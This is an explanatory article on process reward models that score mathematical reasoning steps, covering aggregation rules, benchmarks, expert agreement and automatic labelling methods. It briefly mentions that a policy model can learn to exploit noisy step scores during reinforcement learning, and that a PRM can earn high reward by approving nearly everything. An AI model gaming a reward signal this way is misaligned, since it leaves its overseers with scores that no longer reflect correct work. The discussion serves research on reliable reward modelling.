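# Process reward models as judges of reasoning steps: label sources, accuracy and over-optimisation

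## What process reward models score and how the scores are used

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a piece of reasoning. The reasoning is usually a large language model's written solution to a mathematics problem, and the score estimates whether the step is correct. An outcome reward model (ORM), trained on whether final answers were correct, gives one score to a whole solution. The model that wrote the solution is called the policy model.

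Reasoning steps are scored individually because a right answer can rest on wrong reasoning, and because a single grade for a whole solution doesn't show where it went wrong. However, scoring steps requires more labels. An outcome reward model (ORM) needs one mark per solution, which a program can supply by comparing the final answer with a reference. A process reward model (PRM) needs a label for every step, usually "correct" or "incorrect".

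The division of a solution into steps is a convention. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let’s Verify Step by Step*, trained their policy model to put each step on a new line, while Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, split solutions at blank lines. Nearly all of this work is on mathematics, where final answers are easy to check, and the figures below are for mathematics unless otherwise noted.

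### The basic form

The problem and the steps so far go in, and a number between 0 and 1 comes out. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write this as

rₜ = σ( f(x, s₁, …, sₜ) )

where x is the problem, s₁ to sₜ are the steps up to the one under examination, f is the network's raw output and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The network itself is an ordinary language model with a small change at the end. Zhang and colleagues took out the part that predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) and put in two layers that produce a single number at the last token of each step. Lightman and colleagues kept the token-predicting part and trained it to produce a one-token verdict after each step, so that one pass over the solution yields all the scores.

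Training pushes the scores towards the step labels by means of the cross-entropy loss. With y = 1 for a step labelled correct and y = 0 for one labelled incorrect, the loss on one step is

−( y · ln r + (1 − y) · ln(1 − r) )

and the losses add up over the steps. Take a step with a score of 0.9. If its label is "correct", the loss is 0.11. If its label is "incorrect", the loss is 2.30, about twenty times as much, so confident disagreement with the label costs the most. The formula takes the label as given. Where the labeller erred, the same penalty pushes the PRM towards the error.

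Steps after the first mistake are hard to label, because a valid deduction from a false premise is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Lightman et al. and Zhang et al. left those steps out of training. Uesato et al. (2022) marked them all incorrect in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*.

### Correct so far, or likely to succeed

A score of 0.9 can mean that a step is correct or that a right answer is still likely from there, depending on the model. People call both kinds of model PRMs, which causes confusion.

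A step can be wrong and still be likely to lead to the right answer, as in a solution printed by Uesato and colleagues. The problem is to find how many face masks a man uses every two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The policy model first correctly worked out 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied 6 by 2 to get 12, which is the right answer even though the step makes no sense. If the score measures correctness, it should be close to 0 for that step. If it measures the chance of success, it should be close to 1, because all that remains is to copy out the 12.

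A correct step can also have a low chance of success. Suppose the first line of a solution to an olympiad problem sets up the equations correctly, but the policy model reaches the right answer to such problems only one time in eight. The line's correctness score should be near 1, but its chance of success is 0.125. If a stronger model finishes the solution instead, the chance of success rises even though the line is the same.

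Zhang and colleagues reserve the name PRM for models that judge whether a step is correct, and call models that predict whether a solution will succeed value models. By that standard, many published PRMs are value models, because they were trained on rollout labels. These labels are estimated by having a model finish the solution several times from a given step and counting how often it gets the right answer. Human labels can also mix correctness with the chance of success. Uesato and colleagues told their labellers to flag a step if it stated something incorrect, but also if the correct solution could not be reached without undoing it, which is a judgement about the chance of success.

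On easy problems, a right final answer usually means the reasoning was sound, but on hard problems it often doesn't. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check 3,400 model-written solutions step by step. Among solutions with the right final answer, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 18.8% of those to MATH (competition problems) and 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH (olympiad-level problems). The solutions came from open models from 2024 or earlier, and stronger models may well make such errors less often.

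### One number for a whole solution

The most common use of a process reward model (PRM) is best-of-N selection, which samples N solutions to a problem and keeps the one the PRM scores highest. Because a PRM scores individual steps, an aggregation rule turns the step scores into a single score for each solution. The usual rules take the product, minimum or mean of the step scores, or use only the last step's score.

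| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Mean | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.95, 0.30, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

Solution A has one low-scoring step among four high-scoring ones, and solution B has middling scores throughout. Taking the product or the minimum of the step scores favours B, while taking the mean or the last step's score favours A. If A's third step is an error, the mean and last-step rules select a flawed solution.

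Lightman and colleagues define a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct, which they calculate by multiplying the step probabilities. This penalises long solutions. For example, five steps at 0.95 give 0.77, and ten give 0.60. An appendix to *Let's Verify Step by Step* acknowledges a slight penalty, but using the minimum step score instead made little difference there, with 78.2% of problems solved under the product and 77.6% under the minimum. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) uses the minimum on the principle that one error invalidates a proof, although the mean did slightly better in its own tests.

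The rule for combining step scores should depend on what the scores mean. If each score estimates the chance that the solution will succeed, multiplying them counts the same uncertainty repeatedly, and the last score already takes the whole solution into account. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using the last score for PRMs trained on rollout labels, and the product or minimum for those trained on labels from people or from a language model acting as judge. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) likewise reports that using the last score worked poorly for PRMs trained on human labels and much better for those trained on rollout labels.

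The theory is sound, but the results are mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' detailed results, three public PRMs trained on rollout labels did best under the last-step rule on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, but none of them did when scores were averaged over seven benchmarks. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, for example, averaged 64.1% with the last step, 64.2% with the product and 64.5% with the minimum. Other teams' results do not settle which rule is best either. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025), the minimum tracked right answers best overall, with the last step second. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the last step beat the product by at most one percentage point on average across three policy models. The choice of rule probably changes scores by about a point in most settings, which is often as large as the gap between competing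 PRMs, so it helps to check the rule before comparing two published best-of-N figures.

### Best-of-N and the first comparisons

The standard baseline for best-of-N is majority voting, which needs no reward model: sample N solutions and take the most frequent final answer. Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, made the first thorough comparison in 2022, drawing 96 solutions per GSM8K problem from a 70-billion-parameter model. Majority voting gave a wrong final answer on 22.3% of problems, selection with an ORM on 14.8% and selection with a PRM on 14.1%. (Strictly, this was a vote weighted by reward scores. Simply keeping the top-scored solution did about a point worse.)

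Uesato and colleagues also had people look for bad steps in solutions with right answers. Raters found at least one in 11.4% of these solutions under majority voting, 4.4% with the ORM and 3.5% with the PRM. Both reward models greatly reduced the error rate, and the difference between them is well within the disagreement among raters. Oddly, the ORM's predictions matched the human step labels more often (85%) than the outcome labels it was trained on (77%). The researchers suspected that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warned that this result might be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers.

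The following year, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that a PRM clearly outperformed an ORM. They fine-tuned the PRM from the base version of GPT-4 on PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human step labels, and tested it on 500 MATH problems with 1,860 sampled solutions each. The solution the PRM chose was correct on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions sampled per problem. The PRM also led on 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, scoring 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting.

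Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that differences in the training data made this comparison uneven. The ORM had about ten times as much data, while the PRM's data leaned heavily towards convincing wrong solutions. They therefore ran a second comparison with small models trained on identical solutions, where only the labels differed, and step labels gave better results at every data size. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used their own large PRM as the labeller, which means the cleanest early evidence for step labels came from models trained on another model's judgements.

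PRMs have had smaller leads in later work. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem on seven benchmarks. Selecting answers with a 72-billion-parameter PRM gave 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for an ORM of the same size and 66.2% for majority voting. A perfect selector would have reached 74.7%, the share of problems on which at least one of the eight answers was right.

### Search and reinforcement learning

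A PRM can also guide generation before a solution is complete. In the simplest form of guided search, the policy model proposes several candidates for the next step, the PRM scores them, and the highest-scoring one is kept. This repeats until the policy model reaches an answer. Zhang and colleagues tried this with eight candidates per step and reached 66.6%, against 66.5% for best-of-8 with an ORM. Earlier, Uesato and colleagues found that selecting after every step was slightly worse than selecting among finished solutions.

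A step can be correct without leading to a solution, and a greedy search cannot go back and choose another. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the more natural guide for search is a value model, which scores the chance of success, or some combination of that score and a correctness score.

The third use is reinforcement learning, which treats the scores as a reward and trains the policy model to increase it. In one version, Uesato and colleagues used a PRM to choose the best of 96 candidate steps at each point, then trained the policy model to imitate the results. Final-answer error was 12.9%, compared with 12.7% for a version that used an ORM. *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023) combined step scores by average, product, maximum or minimum and used the result as the reward in PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Training can also reward each step separately. In *Enhancing Large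 Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude from the literature that PRMs often beat ORMs at selection and search but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear, partly because the policy model can learn to exploit noisy step scores during training.

### Balanced F1

Best-of-N evaluation checks only final answers, so a PRM can do well on it while missing bad steps. The first-error task tests step judgements directly by requiring the PRM to identify the earliest wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. If the PRM outputs numerical scores, its answer is the first step that scores below a threshold.

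*ProcessBench* scores a PRM by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, which it calls F1. That name usually refers to the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so "balanced F1" is the safer term. Plain accuracy is a poor summary because a PRM that passes every solution gets credit for all the sound ones, while its balanced F1 is zero. If a PRM finds the first error in 4 of 10 flawed solutions and passes 9 of 10 sound ones, the ordinary average is 65%, but balanced F1 is 2 × 0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 + 0.9), or 55%.

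Real PRMs can come close to that extreme. Zhang and colleagues trained one on the public Math-Shepherd rollout labels. It passed 93.8% of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions but found the first error in only 7.4% of the flawed ones, for a balanced F1 of 13.7%.

### Written checks and implicit scores

The PRMs described so far are discriminative, which means they produce a number with no explanation. A generative PRM first writes out a check of the step and then gives a verdict. The verdict is commonly turned into a score by dividing the probability the model assigns to "yes" as the next word by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" is three times as probable as "no", the score is 0.75. Liu and colleagues find that generative reward models typically do better than discriminative ones built on the same base model, especially at selection and search, but writing out the check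 takes time and computation.

Implicit PRMs dispense with step labels altogether. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, start from two copies of a language model, freeze one as a reference and train the other on outcome labels alone. They define the reward for a solution y as

β · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where π(y) is the probability of the solution under the trained copy, π_ref(y) its probability under the frozen one, and β a scaling constant. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm breaks up into a sum with one term per token. Adding the terms that belong to a step gives that step's score, which need not lie between 0 and 1. Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total up to any step is a kind of weighted average of the outcome reward over all the ways the reference model might finish from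 there. That puts implicit PRMs in the chance-of-success family, with each step's score measuring how far the step moved the estimate.

The implicit method is attractive because it takes less computation. By their estimate, collecting rollout labels takes 38.8 times more computation than training an ORM, and their implicit PRM still beat their reimplementation of a rollout-trained one at best-of-N on MATH. Adding step labels to the training did not improve it further. But best-of-N tests only final answers. Zhang and colleagues tested two implicit PRMs on the first-error task, and both had a balanced F1 of about 31%, compared with 56.5% for a PRM of the same size trained on human step labels.

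## Human step labels and how often experts agree

Every accuracy figure for a PRM measures agreement with some labeller. On ProcessBench, the labeller is a panel of people trained in mathematics, and a PRM scores lower whenever its judgement differs from the panel's, even where the panel was wrong.

An objective step label would depend only on the step and what came before it, not on who reads it. Some labels come close. In a solution printed by Zheng and colleagues, a model has to find the angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. It gets 28° instead of 152° because it writes that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), when the two sides have opposite signs. Anyone who knows trigonometry would mark the same step. Other labels depend on a rule that someone chose, such as how much justification a step needs. Two competent people who follow different rules will give different labels without either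 making a mistake.

In practice, a human step label is objective to the extent that a written rule determines it and competent people applying the rule separately choose the same label. Their agreement doesn't guarantee that the label is correct, since annotators who work from the same reference solution can miss the same error. Computer-checked proofs don't depend on human readers, but they only cover reasoning that someone has translated into a formal language.

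### Choices that decide the label

Language models write steps of varying length. Zheng and colleagues found that some solutions were split into short fragments while others packed several arguments into one paragraph. They therefore had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, divide the solutions again, without changing the wording, into the steps that human experts would label. They removed solutions whose final answer changed in the process. Step length matters because a longer step has more places to go wrong, and labelling it as the first wrong step locates the error less precisely.

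Annotators also need a rule for claims that are true but unjustified. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity. It gives annotators a short list of error types and otherwise relies on their expertise. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of solutions to olympiad problems, gives annotators much more detailed instructions. A step that invokes a theorem is correct only if the theorem's assumptions hold and the step applies it properly. If the model writes that case 2 follows by a similar argument to case 1, the annotator must check that it does. If a proof omits a case altogether, no written step contains the error, so the annotator marks the last step as incorrect.

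Benchmarks also differ in how they treat valid steps that follow an error. The cosine solution next uses the fact that cosine is an even function to get cos(−28°) = cos 28°. This equation is true, but the −28° came from the false identity. ProcessBench has no label for this step because its annotators mark only the first error. Under Hard2Verify's rules, the step is incorrect because it builds on a mistake, so a PRM that judges each step in isolation would accept it and lose credit on that benchmark.

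Finally, a step can be correct but useless. In *PRMBench*, a benchmark of solutions with deliberately planted errors, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) count redundant steps as faults, though they acknowledge that redundancy doesn't affect correctness. About a quarter of their cases (1,516 of 6,216) test for redundancy or circular reasoning. A PRM trained purely on correctness should do badly on these cases, so a low score on them is weak evidence of how well it judges mathematical correctness.

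### Labelling at scale

Each step in PRM800K, the training set behind *Let's Verify Step by Step*, is labelled positive, neutral or negative. The appendix on labelling defines a neutral step as appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step meets the same criteria and also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative. The main text instead describes the neutral label as a way to record ambiguity, for example when a step is subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor suggestion. The label therefore seems to cover both harmless restatements and dubious ideas. *Let's Verify Step by Step* left open whether to treat neutral steps as correct or incorrect, and got its best results by treating them as correct.

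In an early phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, labellers judged several alternative next steps at each point and could write their own if all were bad. This was slow and repetitive. For the remaining labels, they read complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. Because the researchers favoured convincing wrong solutions when choosing what to label, only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reach the correct answer, although 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct.

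Labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one method. ProcessBench and Hard2Verify did supply reference solutions, which make errors easier to spot but may lead labellers to distrust an unfamiliar but valid approach.

To join the main phase, labellers had to match the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. They were given more test questions during the work, and the researchers removed labellers whose quality slipped too far. The researchers collected 1,085,590 labels, and about 800,000 remained after they took out the quality-control labels and the steps that labellers could not complete. The paper gives no rate of agreement between labellers, so the main published clue to the labels' reliability is the 75% threshold, which is not very reassuring.

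### How often the experts agreed

ProcessBench has 3,400 cases: 400 from GSM8K and 1,000 each from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models generated the solutions. The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an exam and a tutorial, but they still hesitated over olympiad problems they weren't sure how to solve. So Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions, but still instructed them to check every step of the model's solution.

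Three experts read each solution and named the first wrong step, or reported none. If they disagreed, a fourth expert and, if needed, a fifth joined until three gave the same answer. If no three of the five agreed, the researchers discarded the solution. They discarded about 30% of the solutions over the whole annotation process.

| Problems | First three agreed, flawed solutions | First three agreed, sound solutions | Right answers with a flawed step |
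|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

Experts agree less often on harder problems, and much less often on flawed solutions than on correct ones. The second gap arises partly because annotators who think a solution is sound have only one answer to give, while those who think it is flawed agree only if they pick the same step out of eight or nine. Two experts may both be certain that an argument fails and still disagree about whether it fails at step 4 or step 5. The published figures don't separate this disagreement from disagreement about whether there is an error at all.

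The agreement rates cover only the solutions kept in the benchmark. Averaged over all four sets, the first three annotators agreed on about 66% of these. If 30% of all solutions were discarded, they agreed on roughly 46% of the full set. For 26.6% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that were kept, all five experts were needed to get three matching answers, so two of the five disagreed with the label that the benchmark treats as correct.

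These numbers also give a rough idea of what a single expert would score. On Omni-MATH, the average annotator matched the final label on about 83% of flawed solutions and 94% of sound ones, for a balanced F1 of about 88%. This overstates how well an expert would score, because the annotators' own votes helped set the label and the most contentious cases were removed. A PRM that scored well above 88% on Omni-MATH would agree with the panel more often than its average member did, and it would be hard to tell whether it was better at mathematics or better at predicting the panel's labels.

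Agreement is also lower on harder items in other datasets. *MathDebugger* (2025), a collection of synthetic mathematics questions and answers containing errors, reports agreement on correctness of at least 0.87 for easier items and at least 0.72 for harder ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### The effect of discarding disputed solutions

Discarding disputed cases makes the remaining labels more reliable. If experts can't agree on where the first error is, scoring two PRMs on that solution mostly adds noise to the comparison.

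When disputed solutions are dropped, the measured accuracy describes only the clearer cases, but a PRM in use has to score whatever the policy model writes, including steps that experts would dispute. Suppose a PRM matches the label on 80% of the solutions that were kept, and these are 70% of the total. If the other 30% have true labels that nobody has established, the PRM's accuracy on the full set could be anywhere from 56% to 86%. If it got half of them right, its accuracy would be 71%.

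The discarded 30% of solutions probably include disproportionately many flawed solutions to olympiad problems, because these needed extra annotators most often among the solutions that were kept. A reliable PRM would also be most useful for such solutions.

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024), which deals with question answering instead of mathematics, kept disputed labels rather than discarding them. Five annotators labeled each step, and the published data includes all five labels. Agreement on whether a step was logically correct was only 0.46, where 0 is again chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 18% of answers with a badly disputed step went into a separate subset, so anyone can test a model on them. Recent benchmarks outside mathematics mostly discard disputed cases. *LSR-Ben* (2026), on science and logic, keeps only labels with a majority behind them, and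 *AudioProcessBench* (2026), on reasoning about audio, drops a reasoning trace sent for full human review if three annotators give it three inconsistent labels.

### Right answers with flawed reasoning

In ProcessBench, correct final answers more often came from solutions with flawed steps as the problems got harder, up to 51.8% (259 of 500) on Omni-MATH. The rate rose for every model that wrote solutions, and no model stood out as especially bad.

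How serious the 51.8% figure is depends on what counts as an error. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as one, and its annotators didn't record error types, so we can't tell how many of the 259 solutions state something false and how many only leave a gap. Many olympiad answers can be guessed from small cases, and a solution that does this gets the right number without proving it. Under a strict standard it is flawed, although every sentence in it may be true. However, if flawed solutions were disputed, and therefore discarded, more often than sound ones, the flawed share of all solutions with right answers is higher than 51.8%.

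People also find these solutions unusually hard to judge. Uesato and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate expected by chance. When two raters named the first wrong step in the training solutions, κ was 0.915. *GRACE* (2023), a study of guided step-by-step generation, used the same instructions and got 0.93 on 100 solutions. But when raters judged whether solutions with right final answers were entirely correct, κ fell to 0.34.

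The raw agreement in that second test was 87%, which sounds fine. However, most right-answer solutions to grade-school problems are sound, so two raters who pass nearly everything will agree about 80% of the time by luck. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a wrong final answer usually comes with a clear-cut mistake, whereas errors behind a right answer are subtler. (The 0.915 is also somewhat inflated, because they had already removed four of their 21 raters for poor agreement on the same set of problems.)

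Disagreement between raters has a large effect on the reported error rates. The 3.5% rate of flawed reasoning under PRM selection is an average over raters. The rate was 0.5% when a solution counted as flawed only if both raters found an error, and 6.5% when one rater was enough. For majority voting, the range was 4.8% to 18.0%. PRM800K is of little use for settling this because so few of its solutions end in right answers.

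### Frontier proofs and planted errors

Hard2Verify uses solutions from stronger models than ProcessBench does, and more of its problems lack a short final answer. Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from recent olympiads and collected solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were frontier models in 2025. Of the resulting samples, 78.5% are open-ended. After filtering, they had 200 solutions containing 1,860 steps, of which 780 were labelled incorrect. Steps that build on an earlier error are also labelled incorrect, so many of the 780 may be sound deductions from an earlier mistake.

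The work took over 500 hours. Annotators needed 90 minutes on average to grade a solution, and up to four hours for the longest. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Three rounds of review followed the annotation, but Pandit and colleagues don't report how often reviewers changed a label or how often annotators agreed. Reviewing an existing label is a weaker check than labelling blind, because the reviewer starts from someone else's answer. Annotators could consult language models, so the labels may not be fully independent of the kind of system they are used to test.

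PRMBench avoids most of this labour. Song and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite fully correct PRM800K solutions to contain a particular type of error, so in principle the labels are known in advance. Five volunteers with bachelor's degrees or the equivalent then checked 10% of the cases and judged over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable. If the unchecked cases are similar, up to about 450 of them would fail the same check. A case can fail because its error is implausible or of the wrong type, as well as because its label is wrong. Three other volunteers tried the task themselves on 450 cases and scored 83.8 out of 100. Only one person judged each case, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from human error and how much from bad labels.

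| | PRM800K | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller | Screened labellers | Three to five doctoral-level experts | Annotators, mostly with graduate degrees, plus three reviews | GPT-4o, with people checking 10% |
| Steps after the first error | No label | No label | Incorrect if built on the error | Labelled individually |
| Correct but useless step | Neutral | Not a listed error | Correct | Fault in some categories |
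| Published agreement between people | None | 47.8% to 95.9% for the first three | None | None |

Pandit and colleagues object that planted errors may not resemble the ones models make naturally. That seems right, and it limits what a PRMBench score can predict about a PRM in use. ProcessBench has the best-documented labels of the four, mainly because it reports the disagreement among its annotators. Hard2Verify is closer to the proofs people now want checked, but readers have to take the reliability of its labels on trust.

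### Errors in the labels

There is little evidence on outright labelling mistakes, and most of it comes from the people who built the datasets. Zheng and colleagues found that their experts had judged under 1% of solutions to be sound even though the final answer was marked wrong. Either the experts missed an error or the reference answer was faulty, and the researchers removed these cases. This check can't detect a flaw that three experts miss in a solution with a correct final answer.

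Uesato and colleagues printed five randomly chosen solutions that had right answers but contained a step marked as wrong. They dispute one of the five labels, because the annotator had faulted a correct solution for a blank line before the answer. Another label marks as wrong the statement that 60 cookies at $0.10 each cost $6, where the only visible fault is a rounding error in an embedded calculation. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) reports large variation in agreement even on whether a step's calculations were right.

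PRMBench's showcase example has a similar problem. The task is to compute a product of four terms involving cosines, and GPT-4o inserted a detour through the formula for a sum of sines. The labels mark steps 8 to 15 as wrong, but step 9 only states the true identity sin a + sin b = 2 sin((a + b)/2) cos((a − b)/2), and step 15 gives the correct answer, 1/8. Song and colleagues define this type of error as a statement that contradicts established truth, which step 9 does not do. One could defend the label because the formula is irrelevant to the problem, but that would be judging the step's relevance rather than its correctness. A version of Gemini 2.0, one of the models they tested, scored the identity as valid and lost credit for it.

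## How step labels are produced automatically

People can't label steps fast enough for most training sets. Hard2Verify's annotators took 90 minutes per solution on average. At that rate, labelling the 860,000 solutions in one of Zhang and colleagues' training sets would have taken about 1.3 million hours. Solutions to easier problems take much less time to label, but few research groups could pay people to label that many.

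Developers use language models to label steps. These labels are either rollout labels, which estimate the chance of success from a step, or judge-written labels, which a model gives when asked whether the step is correct.

### Rollout labels

The version that most later work copies comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, they give a language model the problem and the solution up to and including that step, and the model writes n completions, each ending in a final answer. A program compares these answers with the known one. If k of the n answers are right, the label is either

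soft label = k / n

or

hard label = 1 if k ≥ 1, and 0 if k = 0

If two of eight completions from a step reach the correct answer, the step's soft label is 0.25 and its hard label is 1. No person or model examines the step itself.

Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions, using eight completions per step from the mathematics model LLemma-7B. They trained on hard labels, mainly for convenience, because an ordinary language model can learn to output one of two tokens. The tokens mean "has potential" and "no potential", which fits because the label describes a chance of success.

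The labels were useful for choosing between answers. Given 256 solutions per problem from LLaMA2-70B, a PRM trained on them picked a correct answer on 44.5% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for majority voting. With solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-67B, the PRM's lead over majority voting shrank from 5.1 points to 1.6 (47.0% against 45.4%).

### Finding the first error by binary search

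Labelling every step of an eight-step solution takes 64 completions at eight per step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduced this number with a method called OmegaPRM. Since a PRM needs labels only up to the first error, the method searches for that error by repeatedly halving the solution.

The search for the first error starts at the midpoint of the solution. If any completion from there reaches the right answer, the first half counts as correct and the search moves to the second half. If none does, the error is probably in the first half. In the paper's worked example, a quarter of the completions from step 4 succeed, so the search moves later. Half of those from step 6 succeed, and none from step 7, so step 7 is the first error. This takes three rounds of completions instead of one per step. For a solution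 with M steps and k completions per round, the number of completions grows with k log M rather than kM.

This saving depends on an assumption, stated by Luo and colleagues, that the completions produce no false positives or negatives. If a completion recovers from a wrong step, the search discards the half that contains the error and places the first error too late. Labelling every step can go wrong in the same way, but it gives more evidence of the mistake. For example, if no completions from step 3 succeed but several from step 5 do, that suggests the label on step 3 is wrong. A binary search usually runs completions from only one of those two steps.

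OmegaPRM also reuses its completions. A completion that ends in a wrong answer is a new flawed solution with the same opening steps, so the method stores it and can search it later. Stored completions form a tree, and the method picks the next one to search partly by the score

α^(1 − c) · β^(length / L)

where c is the share of completions from that point that succeeded, L is a constant, and α and β are constants no greater than 1. The score is high for short completions that failed where most others succeeded. Such failures contain mistakes that the model could have avoided, and Luo and colleagues expected a PRM to learn the most from those. A separate bonus favours parts of the tree that the search has seldom visited.

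The method produced over 1.5 million step labels. Combining the resulting PRM with majority voting raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini Pro on 500 MATH problems from 51% to 69.4%, so only part of the gain comes from the labels.

### Noise in rollout labels

A rollout label can be wrong in either direction. The completing model may recover from a wrong step, or it may fail after a correct one. How often this happens follows from the model's success rate. Suppose a step is wrong, but the model recovers from it 10% of the time. With eight completions and one success counting as correct, the step passes with probability

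1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%

Now suppose a step is correct, but the problem is hard and the model succeeds from there only 20% of the time. The step fails with probability

0.8⁸ ≈ 17%

The obvious remedies are to demand more successes or to sample more completions. Neither solves the problem:

| Rule for "correct" | Wrong step passes (10% recovery) | Correct step fails (20% success) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 success in 8 | 57% | 17% |
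| At least 2 successes in 8 | 19% | 50% |
| At least 1 success in 32 | 97% | under 0.1% |

Requiring two successes instead of one accepts fewer wrong steps but rejects more correct ones. Sampling 32 completions labels nearly all the correct steps as correct, but also nearly all the wrong ones, because a model with any chance of recovering from a wrong step will do so if sampled enough times. Soft labels need no threshold, but with unlimited sampling they would converge to 0.10 for the wrong step and 0.20 for the correct one, which barely distinguishes the two.

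Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 on three million solutions. As the threshold rose, their PRMs got worse at both best-of-8 and ProcessBench, so they recommend counting a step as correct if even one completion succeeds. Hard and soft labels at first had the same average balanced F1, 40.2%. After Zhang and colleagues removed much of the noise, hard labels did substantially better. They argue that soft labels wrongly mark down correct steps and that eight completions give only a crude estimate. When the true success rate is 50%, the standard error with eight completions is about 18 percentage points.

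Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, measured the noise in hard rollout labels by comparing them with the human labels in the test portion of PRM800K. Across seven models used to complete the solutions, the rollout labels matched the human ones on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. The paper's accuracy and F1 figures imply a fairly even mix of correct and incorrect steps, so always giving the more common label would have matched on about 50% to 60%.

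More capable models did not produce better labels in that test. Completions from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave 61.0% agreement, compared with 65.5% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. A stronger model reaches the right answer more often from correct steps, but also from wrong ones. Xie and colleagues found that the mismatch with human labels persisted even when they sampled more completions.

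### Labelling the change in success

Another approach compares the success rate before and after a step. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEPWISER*, point out that the one-success rule gives the same label to a step that raises the rate from 10% to 50% and one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. One of their alternatives labels a step good if the rate after it, divided by the rate before it, exceeds a threshold.

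Comparing the success rate before and after a step should catch some wrong steps from which a model can still recover, because the rate usually drops after a mistake. But small changes are hard to measure. At a true rate of 60%, eight completions give a standard error of about 17 points, which is too large to reliably detect a fall to 55%. The label also still measures the chance of success, which a correct step can lower if it leads to a difficult route.

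Xiong and colleagues found that, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the one-success rule labelled 70.2% of steps as correct, so a PRM in training could get a high reward by approving almost everything. They removed examples from the larger class until the two classes were equal in size. They also found that splitting solutions at blank lines often separates an equation from the sentence that explains it, so they trained the policy model to mark off longer steps, each with a single purpose. Longer steps give the PRM more to judge, and there are fewer of them to label.

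### Asking a language model

Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM to label the training data for their smaller ones, an early case of one model judging steps for another. Most step labels from model judges now come from a general-purpose language model given only a written prompt, which takes the place of an annotator's instructions.

Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. They gave it the problem and the numbered paragraphs of the solution, but no reference answer. They instructed it to analyse each paragraph in turn, recalculating where necessary, and to explain any error it found. The judge must stop at the first paragraph with an error and conclude "Incorrect", or conclude "Correct" if it finds none. If it stops at paragraph 3, the first two paragraphs are labelled "correct" and the third "incorrect". One response therefore labels a whole solution, whereas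 rollout labelling would need dozens of completions.

Small differences in the wording of a prompt can change the labels, as they can with human annotators. Zhang and colleagues ask in their prompt whether a paragraph is logically and mathematically valid. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) tells its judge to mark a step incorrect if it has any "errors or omissions". A true statement that lacks a justification could pass under the first prompt and fail under the second.

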